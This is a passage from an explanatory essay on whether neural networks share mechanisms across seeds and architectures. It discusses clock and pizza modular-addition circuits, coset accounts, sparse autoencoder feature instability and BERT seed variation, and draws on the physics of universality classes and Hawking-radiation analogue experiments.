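Even weak universality came into question when Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found networks that seemed to do modular addition by a different method. They compared two small transformers with p = 59, one with ordinary attention and one with the same fixed attention for every input. The method of adding angles, which they call the clock, requires multiplying quantities computed from the inputs, and ordinary attention makes this possible. With fixed attention, the network can only add the two embeddings and pass the result through ReLU units.

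They call the alternative the pizza. If we add the embeddings of a and b, we get

cos(wa) + cos(wb) = 2cos(w(a − b)/2) cos(w(a + b)/2)

and the same formula for the sines, with sin(w(a + b)/2) as the last factor. The midpoint of the two embeddings therefore lies on a line through the centre of the circle, and the angle of this line depends only on a + b. To find the answer, the network has to work out which line, or which pair of opposite pizza slices, contains the midpoint. It can do this with absolute values, since |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t, and a pair of ReLU units can compute an absolute value. The score for answer c is then about

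|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

This is the clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart the inputs are. If a and b are nearly opposite on the circle, their midpoint is near the centre, where all the slices meet. With p = 59 and k = 1, the factor is 1 when a equals b and about 0.03 when they differ by 29.

Zhong and colleagues tested this by removing all but one circle from the embeddings. The network with fixed attention then got only 32.8% of the sums right, failing at particular values of a − b, as the pizza formula predicts. With three circles it got 91.4% right. For each isolated circle, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in this network's scores and the clock formula about 75%. The network with ordinary attention got every sum right with three circles, and its accuracy with one circle did not depend on a − b.

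They also trained networks with mixtures of fixed and ordinary attention. Networks with mostly fixed attention tended to use the pizza, while those with mostly ordinary attention tended to use the clock. Wider networks needed more ordinary attention before they switched to the clock. Other networks used neither method. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers had circular embeddings, compared with 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The networks in these comparisons all answered every held-out sum correctly, so their accuracy did not reveal the differences.

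### Cosets

Researchers can also disagree about the same networks. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) repeated Chughtai's set-up for shuffles of five and six cards and came to a different conclusion. It found that almost every unit took only a few distinct values, and that these values sorted the shuffles into cosets. A coset is the set you get by combining one fixed member of a group with every member of a smaller group inside it. For example, all the shuffles that move the card in place 5 to place 1 form a coset.

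They describe a unit that helps to test whether a combined shuffle belongs to this coset. The first shuffle moves the card in place 5 to some place m, and the second moves the card in some place n to place 1. The combined shuffle takes the card from 5 to 1 only if m = n. The input from the first shuffle is −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 for m = 1 to 5, and the input from the second is the same number with the opposite sign for n = 1 to 5. Their sum is 2(m − n), which is zero only when the places match. A ReLU unit also outputs zero for negative sums, so a second unit with the signs reversed is needed to detect them. If both units output zero, the card went from 5 to 1. There are 25 such pairs of start and end places, and together they identify every one of the 120 shuffles.

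This account doesn't require matrix multiplication, but the two accounts overlap more than they seem to. The numbers −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 add up to zero, and any quantity that depends only on where one card goes and averages zero over all shuffles is a weighted sum of entries in Chughtai's 4-by-4 code. The same is true of a signal for where a card ends up after both shuffles, once we subtract its average. A researcher who looks for the matrix code will therefore find it in the embeddings and the hidden layer even if the network uses cosets, so finding it there doesn't show how the network computed it.

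Stander and colleagues tested their account by changing parts of the network to see whether its behaviour changed as predicted. But they warn that it is very difficult to be confident about such conclusions, even for a task this simple.

### One algorithm behind the variants?

Cosets also suggest a way to unify the clock and the pizza. When p is a product of two numbers with no common factor, we can do modular addition in parts. Suppose p is 91, which is 7 × 13. If the answer leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10, by the Chinese remainder theorem. The numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by 7, such as 3, 10 and 17, form a coset.

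The theorem doesn't help when p is a prime such as 59. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that networks use an approximate version of it. On the circle with frequency 17, numbers that differ by 7 are next to each other, so the neighbours of 10 are 3 and 17. Its neighbours are 6 and 14 on the circle with frequency 15, and 30 and 49 on the circle with frequency 3. A unit that responds most strongly to a sum of 10 also responds to nearby sums on its circle, and the paper calls this group of numbers an approximate coset. Each frequency therefore leaves several candidates for the sum, but only 10 ranks highly on all three circles.

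They prove that a few frequencies are enough. If p is 59, five frequencies chosen at random have at least a 90% chance of making the correct answer's score exceed every other answer's by a tenth of the maximum score. If p is a thousand times larger, 11 are enough. In the networks they trained, the number of frequencies also grew roughly as the logarithm of p.

They examined transformers with both kinds of attention and networks without attention, all with one to four layers. In nearly all of them, the input to a first-layer unit was close to a wave in a plus a wave in b with the same frequency. In the networks without attention, they could often replace every unit with fitted waves and keep perfect accuracy. Deeper layers of the transformers also needed waves in a + b. When p was 66, which is not prime, networks of every architecture tended to learn frequencies that give exact cosets.

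In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues argue that the clock and the pizza are the same circuit. They took trained models published by Zhong and colleagues and, for one frequency at a time, plotted the inputs to the first-layer units for all pairs a and b. In both the supposed clock and the supposed pizza, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation, and the points filled a disc, as the midpoints in the pizza do. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally.

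However, they looked at the first layer, while much of the evidence for two algorithms came from the outputs, so both sets of measurements may be correct. If the networks use the same algorithm, we still need to explain why, when Zhong and colleagues removed circles, one network lost accuracy at particular values of a − b and the other did not.

The disc isn't universal either. Networks that receive the two embeddings side by side, instead of added together, produce a doughnut-shaped surface in four dimensions. We can turn this surface into the disc by adding its coordinates in pairs, so the networks share a geometry only if we treat surfaces related by this addition as the same.

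### Features in language models

Nobody can list the features that a language model ought to have, so researchers have to find them before comparing them. The simplest candidates are single units. In 2024 Wes Gurnee and co-authors compared five GPT-2 language models that differed only in their random seed, and found that 1–5% of units had counterparts in the other models that responded to the same text.

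This low figure doesn't show that the models have different features, since a feature may not correspond to a single unit. Olah and colleagues found a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They also found that the network detects cars with one unit and then, in the next layer, spreads this information over several units that mainly detect dogs.

Researchers now often use sparse autoencoders to separate such mixtures. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild the activity in one layer of a model by adding up a few directions from a long list. Each direction is a candidate feature. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on the same data and the same language model, changing only the random seed. With a list of about 131,000 features for a layer of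 Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared in the lists from different seeds. They found the same problem in three language models. Features varied less between seeds in an older type of autoencoder than in a newer type called TopK.

These experiments varied the autoencoder's seed and kept the model, Llama 3 8B, fixed, so the differences in features come from the autoencoders. If two autoencoders trained on the same model can differ this much, a similar difference between autoencoders trained on two models wouldn't show that the models differ. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder's features are a useful way to divide up a model's activity, but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

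Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the features that differ between seeds mostly have little effect individually. The features that recur across seeds carry most of the information needed to rebuild the activity and predict the next word. Most of the others respond to rare, superficial patterns in the text.

Even the unstable features seem to reflect something in the model. Suppose some of its activity varies within a plane, like the circle of months. One autoencoder might describe the plane with four directions at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, and another with four at 45°, 135°, 225° and 315°. The two sets have no direction in common but span the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues built an artificial example in which autoencoders reliably recover such a subspace but divide it up differently with each seed.

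### A hundred runs of BERT

We can check a modular addition network on every possible input, but not a language model. Two language models that do equally well on a test may be using different methods that happen to agree on it. Thomas McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen showed this in 2019 in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They trained 100 copies of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They varied only the starting weights of the last layer and the order of the training examples.

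McCoy and colleagues trained 100 copies of a network from the same pretrained model. On the standard test, all of them scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The copies were also tested on pairs of sentences with the same words in a different order. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that relies on shared words will predict that it does. On these pairs, the copies scored anywhere from 0% to 66.2%, so small differences between training runs were enough to change how they handled word order.

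Smith, Reddy and Schwab found that models much larger than BERT also vary with the seed, though modern models would handle these sentences easily.

### Which description do they share?

Whether two networks share a mechanism depends on how finely we describe it. The modular-addition networks show this clearly:

| Description of the network | Same architecture, different seeds | Different architectures |
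|---|---|---|
| The value of every weight | Different | Different |
| The frequencies it uses | Often different | Often different |
| How it combines a and b at each frequency | Often the same | Disputed |
| A few waves whose combined scores pick out the answer | The same in most networks studied | The same in most networks studied |
| It adds modulo p | The same | The same |

Rice's warning that all systems are alike at some level of abstraction applies to the bottom row, because its description is true of any network that gets the sums right, including one that has memorized a table of answers. McCracken and colleagues make a stronger claim, which rules out a memorized table and predicts that the number of frequencies will grow slowly with p.

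They place their algorithm at the computational level, one of three levels that the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished. The computational level describes what problem a system solves, the algorithmic level describes how it solves it, and the implementational level describes the physical parts that carry out the solution. But networks that add correctly already solve the same problem, so agreement at the computational level would not be a discovery. The approximate remainder theorem describes how the networks solve it, so it fits the algorithmic level better, as a less detailed description than the clock or pizza algorithm.

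The right level of detail depends on what we want to explain. The description in terms of a few waves may be enough to explain why networks with different kinds of attention all add correctly, and the kind of attention is then conditionally irrelevant in Woodward's sense. The kind of attention does matter if we want to explain why one of these networks fails on particular sums after we remove most of its circles. Mechanists require a model's variables to correspond to parts of the mechanism, but this doesn't determine the level of detail, because the parts could be single units, groups of units with the same frequency, or whole layers.

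Chughtai and colleagues hope that a periodic table of features may still exist for real tasks, even if each network uses only some of the features in it. The theory that Simon and colleagues propose doesn't need networks to agree in that much detail, since it would mainly predict coarse statistics of training. It could predict the standard test score of all 100 copies of BERT without predicting which copies could tell from a sentence who visited whom.

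## What evidence would establish that a behaviour is shared whatever the details?

Suppose a laboratory trains three architectures to classify photographs, with ten seeds each. In all 30 runs the test error falls as n^(−0.25), where n is the number of training photographs. One possible explanation is that architecture doesn't affect the exponent, but there are three others.

### Four explanations of one agreement

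If the details of the networks are irrelevant, the exponent should stay at 0.25 for other architectures and under other training conditions. But the 30 networks may agree because they all learned from the same photographs with the same recipe. The laboratory could test this by training every architecture on several sources of photographs and with several recipes. Changing only the task would not be enough. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that networks trained with and without labels learn similar representations, but if both kinds saw the same photographs, the data could still be the cause.

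Selection can also produce agreement. Suppose the error of each design falls as n^(−b), with b anywhere from 0.10 to 0.26, and the laboratory discards any design whose error is above 6% after 160,000 photographs. The published exponents will then all lie between 0.235 and 0.26. To rule this out, the laboratory has to keep every run, including the failures. It should also train some designs that nobody uses, because engineers abandoned many designs before the laboratory started.

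The agreement may also be an artefact of measurement, as when wide networks get high similarity scores because they are wide. The laboratory's fitting procedure might return about 0.25 for almost any curve that falls and flattens. The laboratory can check this by running the procedure on simulated curves with exponents of 0.15 and 0.35, using the same noise and values of n as in the real data.

| Reason for the agreement | Change the data and recipe | Keep every run | Fit simulated curves |
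|---|---|---|---|
| The details are irrelevant | Exponent stays at 0.25 | Agreement remains | Procedure finds the true exponents |
| Common cause | Exponent changes | Agreement remains | Procedure finds the true exponents |
| Selection | Exponent stays near 0.25 in the designs kept | Agreement breaks | Procedure finds the true exponents |
| Artefact | Exponent stays at 0.25 | Agreement remains | Procedure returns about 0.25 anyway |

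More than one of these explanations can be true. If all three architectures had an exponent of 0.31 on satellite images and 0.22 on X-rays, the data would determine the exponent. Once the data were fixed, changing the architecture would make no further difference, which Woodward calls conditional irrelevance.

### Deciding what counts as an exception

Researchers should define the behaviour before they train anything. Otherwise they could measure 20 quantities and report only the one on which the architectures agree. If each quantity has an independent 5% chance of agreeing by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. Researchers also have to choose a tolerance, and the spread between seeds limits how tight it can be. If measured exponents vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.03, a tolerance of ±0.02 around 0.25 would reject about half of the runs even if the true exponent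 were exactly 0.25.

A claim of universality also needs to state which systems belong to the class and name some that don't. Rice gives a good example from the study of growing surfaces. The Eden model starts with one filled square on a grid. At each step, we pick a random empty square next to a filled one and fill it. Murray Eden proposed this in 1961 as a model of growing cells, though he admitted that it was not much like real tissue, since his cells never moved or died. Modellers have also applied it to epidemics, forest fires and cities.

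They can do so because the model belongs to the Kardar–Parisi–Zhang (KPZ) class. Rice lists the conditions for membership: growth at each place must depend only on neighbouring places, large valleys must fill quickly, and the growth rate must depend nonlinearly on the local slope. The noise that drives the growth must also be short-lived and without extreme values.

If the surface is one-dimensional, like the edge of a burning sheet of paper, its roughness (the standard deviation of its height) grows as t^(1/3) in the KPZ class. We can find surfaces outside the class by breaking its conditions. If blocks land at random on columns that don't affect one another, valleys don't fill, and the roughness grows as t^(1/2). If valleys fill but the slope doesn't affect the growth rate, the roughness grows as t^(1/4). When a surface has grown for 100 times as long, its roughness is 4.6 times as great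 in the KPZ class, 10 times as great with independent columns, and 3.2 times as great when only the slope condition is broken. A claim about "modern neural networks" is harder to test, because it doesn't specify which networks should behave differently.

We can also change a non-member gradually into a member. Apart from a constant, the KPZ equation is

∂h/∂t = ν ∂²h/∂x² + (λ/2)(∂h/∂x)² + noise

where h is the height at position x, ν sets how quickly valleys fill, and λ sets the effect of the slope. If λ is 0, the roughness grows as t^(1/4). For any other λ it eventually grows as t^(1/3), so the boundary of the class is exactly at λ = 0. But a small λ takes a long time to show its effect. Near λ = 0, enlarging the length scale by a factor of b multiplies λ by √b and the time scale by b², so halving λ makes the wait 16 times longer. A laboratory that stopped too early would put a slightly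 nonlinear surface in the wrong class, much as measurements too far from the critical point made ordinary fluids look like superfluid helium.

Engineers can also change an architecture gradually, for example by building a layer whose output is 1 − s times that of a convolution plus s times that of an attention layer, and raising s from 0 to 1. Zhong and colleagues mixed fixed and ordinary attention in a similar way. If the error exponent were 0.25 for pure convolution and pure attention but 0.18 for an even mixture, the agreement between the pure designs would probably be a coincidence, unless the mixture was harder to train.

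### Three architectures are not thirty

The laboratory has seen no exceptions in 30 runs, but it has tried only three architectures. Suppose a share q of all architectures deviate. If we choose k architectures at random, the chance that none deviates is (1 − q)^k. We can reject any q that makes this chance less than 5%, so the 95% upper bound on q is 1 − 0.05^(1/k).

| Architectures tried, with no exceptions | Upper bound on the share that deviate |
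|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Training three architectures with ten seeds each gives weaker evidence that a behaviour is shared across architectures than training 30 architectures once each. Suppose that half of all architectures show the behaviour with every seed and the other half never do. A laboratory that chooses three architectures independently and trains each with ten seeds has a one in eight chance of seeing no exceptions in its 30 runs. If it chose 30 architectures independently, the chance would be about one in a billion.

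Repeated seeds are still useful because they show how much the seed matters. None of the 50 networks that Chughtai and colleagues trained on card shuffles learned the 6-by-6 code, so we can be 95% confident that fewer than 6% of networks trained in the same way would. We can't assume the seed is irrelevant, since the 100 copies of BERT agreed on the standard test but not on reordered sentences. But testing more seeds can't replace testing more architectures. Papyan and colleagues trained 480 networks from three families, so even if every network showed neural collapse, we could be 95% confident only that fewer than 63% of families don't show it. Mao and colleagues' 2,296 configurations came from six networks, which gives a bound of 39%.

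The bound also assumes that our measurement detects every deviating architecture we test. If it misses half of them, the bound for 30 architectures doubles to 19%.

A more serious problem is that researchers tend to choose popular architectures, many of which are closely related, rather than choosing at random. Two of Papyan and colleagues' three families, ResNet and DenseNet, both use connections that skip layers, so they may not be two independent tests. There is also no agreed list of all possible architectures from which to draw a random sample.

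A laboratory could list 1,000 designs by combining ten patch sizes, five activation functions, five depths and four kinds of normalization, then test 100 of them chosen at random. If 40 failed to train and the other 60 all showed the same behaviour, it could conclude with 95% confidence that at most about 5% of the trainable designs on the list behave differently. This bound would not apply to designs that aren't on the list.

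A derivation can cover designs that nobody has tried. The central limit theorem, for example, applies to every distribution with a finite variance. Its conditions also show where to look for exceptions, so experimenters can test the claim on both sides of the boundary. Wen and colleagues did this for random-features models, and in their simulations Gaussian universality held and failed where they had predicted. Such a test is stronger evidence than many tests well inside the class, because selection or a common cause would rarely make the agreement fail just where the derivation predicts.

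Deriving a boundary for trained networks would be harder, because it isn't clear what should correspond to distance. Greenspan and colleagues think diffusion models are one of the clearest examples of behaviour that resembles renormalization, because the noise level already provides a scale, from a picture's overall composition to its fine texture.

### Collapses that prove little

The laboratory might also rescale its three learning curves and show that they fall onto a single curve. As with the curves for fluids, this is weaker evidence the more freely the laboratory can choose the scales.

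Suppose that after training on n photographs, architecture A has error n^(−1/2) and architecture B has error n^(−1/4). The exponents differ, so cutting the error to a tenth takes 100 times as many photographs for A and 10,000 times as many for B. But if we plot A's error against n and B's error against √n, the curves are identical, because n^(−1/4) equals (√n)^(−1/2).

On logarithmic axes, a power law is a straight line. Multiplying n by a constant shifts the line sideways, and raising n to a power changes its slope. If we can fit both the constant and the power, we can make any falling line coincide with any other. Collapsing the curves this way therefore shows only that both are power laws.

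Some curves that aren't power laws also coincide once we raise x to a fitted power. For example, 1/(1 + x²) plotted against x² is the same curve as 1/(1 + x) plotted against x. But no power of x turns 1/(1 + x) into e^(−x), so this kind of collapse still gives us some evidence about the shape of the curves, though none about whether they share an exponent.

When curves from different systems collapse onto one another after rescaling, we need a null model of what we would see if the systems didn't share the behaviour. A laboratory could simulate curves with exponents chosen at random between 0.1 and 0.5, add realistic noise, and rescale them with as much freedom as it had with the real curves. If the simulated curves collapsed just as well, the real collapse would be no evidence of a shared exponent.

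Qiu and colleagues mostly avoided this problem because they fitted nothing to individual curves. They also suggest estimating γ, the exponent that relates training length to network size, by choosing the value that gives the tightest collapse, because this would use whole learning curves instead of a few points. This seems sensible, but the tightness of the collapse would then no longer be independent evidence that the networks behave alike. The laboratory would have to test the fitted γ on networks left out of the fit, such as larger ones.

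### When nobody can test the system

Physicists have a harder problem with black holes, because they can't measure the behaviour in the systems they care about. In 1975 Stephen Hawking published a derivation showing that black holes emit thermal radiation at a temperature proportional to the strength of gravity at the horizon, the boundary from which light can't escape. For the black holes astronomers have detected, this temperature would be millions of times lower than that of the microwave background filling space, so detecting the radiation directly is almost impossible.

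The derivation of Hawking radiation also relies on unknown physics. Light that escapes from near the horizon is stretched to longer wavelengths, by a factor that grows exponentially with time. The radiation that a distant observer would detect must therefore have started with wavelengths shorter than 10⁻³⁵ metres, where physicists expect an unknown theory of quantum gravity to apply. William Unruh estimated that explaining the radiation one second after a black hole as heavy as the Sun forms requires frequencies whose energy is e^(100,000) times that of the whole universe. Physicists have responded by arguing that the radiation is universal, meaning that it doesn't depend on the unknown physics.

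In *On the Universality of Hawking Radiation* (2018), the philosophers Gryb, Palacios and Thébault compare renormalization with three kinds of argument that Hawking radiation is universal. The first relies on the equivalence principle, that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. A detector accelerating through empty space should register thermal radiation, so a detector held near a horizon should too. The second derives the radiation from the symmetries of the horizon. The third changes how waves of very short wavelength travel and shows that the radiation stays thermal.

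Gryb and colleagues call a behaviour robust if it doesn't depend on the small-scale physics within one type of system, and universal if it doesn't depend on the type of system either. In neural network experiments, testing robustness roughly corresponds to varying the random seed, and testing universality to varying the architecture.

| Quality | Renormalization | Equivalence principle | Horizon symmetries | Changed short waves |
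|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | High | Low | Moderate | Low |
| Universality | High | Moderate | Low | High |
| Physical plausibility (fit to realistic systems) | High | Low | Low | High |
| Comprehensiveness (range of quantities covered) | High | Low | High | Low |
| Empirical support | High | None | None | Some |
| Integration (robustness and universality have a consistent basis) | Yes | No | No | No |

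Each argument scores low for a specific reason. The equivalence principle applies to a detector close to the horizon, but almost all the radiation that reaches a distant observer starts at much shorter wavelengths than that detector would register. The symmetry calculations have covered only horizons that stay in a fixed place, whereas real black holes form by collapse and should slowly evaporate. The short-wave argument covers many systems, including fluids, but it requires that the altered waves never travel faster than light and that the change can be written as a power series. Quantum gravity may not meet these conditions.

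Renormalization does well on every criterion, although Gryb and colleagues mistakenly put real fluids in the class of the two-dimensional Ising model instead of the three-dimensional one. They think renormalization's main strength is integration, because the same fixed point shows both that details don't matter within one kind of magnet and that magnets and fluids behave alike.

It would be useful to add comprehensiveness and integration to the laboratory's standards. To be comprehensive, the laboratory would have to say whether the three architectures agree only on the exponent or also on which photographs they get wrong. The calculation for untrained tanh networks is integrated, because adding layers removes both the effect of the signal's initial size and most of the differences between tanh and similar functions. Qiu and colleagues' explanation of collapse is not integrated, because it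 covers changes in size but not in architecture.

### Learning about black holes from sound

In 1981 Unruh proposed building a fluid version of a black hole. If a fluid flows inward faster than sound travels through it, sound can't escape, and the equations for the sound have the same form as those for light near a black hole. In 2016 Jeff Steinhauer reported finding the equivalent of Hawking radiation in a Bose–Einstein condensate, a gas so cold that its atoms act as a single quantum system. He measured correlations between sound on the two sides of the horizon. Nobody outside a black hole could make the same measurement with light.

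Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues (2016), in *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments*, use probabilities to argue that analogue experiments can support Hawking's prediction that black holes radiate. Let X be the claim that the unknown small-scale physics makes no difference in either the black hole or the fluid used as its analogue, and give X a probability of 50%. Suppose the probability that black holes radiate is 80% if X is true and 40% if it is false, or 60% overall. Suppose also that a fluid experiment has an 82% chance of finding the radiation if X is true and a 50% chance if it is false. If the experiment finds it, the probability of X rises to 62%, and the probability that black holes radiate rises to 65%.

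The 2016 paper *What Can We Learn From Analogue Experiments?* suggests that finding the effect in many different media would make us increasingly confident in the universality argument. Dardashti and colleagues agree but prove that the support eventually levels off. With the probabilities above, five successes in different media would raise the probability that black holes radiate to 77%, but no number of successes could raise it above 80%, which is the probability if X is certain.

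They also prove that we learn less from fluids whose physics we already understand well. If we expected the experiment to succeed 78% of the time even if X were false, one success would raise the probability for black holes only from 60% to 60.5%.

Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich (2018), in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments*, reply that this argument assumes what it needs to prove. They think fluid experiments can confirm that anything our theory of black holes describes accurately will radiate, but not that real black holes do, because we don't know whether the theory describes them accurately. In the calculation, the experiments change the probability that black holes radiate only because we assumed that radiation is more likely if X is true. If we had set that probability at 60% whether or not X is true, it would stay at 60% however many fluids we tested.

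*What's so special about black hole simulations?* (Nappo and Cangiotti, 2025) argues that this objection would rule out too much. Galileo inferred that the Moon has mountains from the resemblance between the wavy lines on its surface and the shadows cast by mountains on Earth. He had to assume that light travels in straight lines on the Moon, which nobody had confirmed, but he still had good evidence for the mountains.

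Nappo and Cangiotti think fluids can provide evidence about black holes because the two are alike in a specific, physical way. A fluid is made of atoms, so it can't carry sound of arbitrarily short wavelength, and quantum gravity may impose a similar limit on light. If the fluid analogue of Hawking radiation appears despite this limit, a similar limit may not prevent the radiation in a black hole. They compare this with testing drugs on mice, where shared ancestry gives us a reason to expect similar results in humans. They don't think the number of different fluids matters much, since we already know that fluids and black holes differ in many ways.

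This seems the best case for the experiments, but it depends on how similar the two limits are, and we can't learn that from fluid experiments. So Crowther and colleagues are right that we need some reason from outside the experiments to link the two systems. That reason can fall short of proof and still be reasonable, as Galileo's assumption about light was. Without such a reason, fluid experiments are still useful for exploring how general the effect is, as Field argues.

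Networks are usually much easier to study than black holes. Field (2021) argues in *Putting theory in its place* that we should expect a universality argument to be relevant to a system only if we know enough about its small-scale structure or can test its large-scale behaviour. With most networks we can do both, because we can read every weight and measure the error. Our position is closer to that of a physicist studying black holes when the network is a company's unpublished model or is too expensive to train. We can then learn about the large model from experiments on small public ones only if we have some reason to put them in the same universality class.

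A shared training recipe could provide that reason, as shared ancestry does for mice and humans. So a common cause that weakens a claim about all architectures may still support a prediction about the next model a company trains. If the laboratory's 30 networks agree only because they share a recipe and a source of photographs, the laboratory could still reasonably predict an exponent of 0.25 for a larger network trained in the same way. Publishing that prediction before training began would make the result a test of it.
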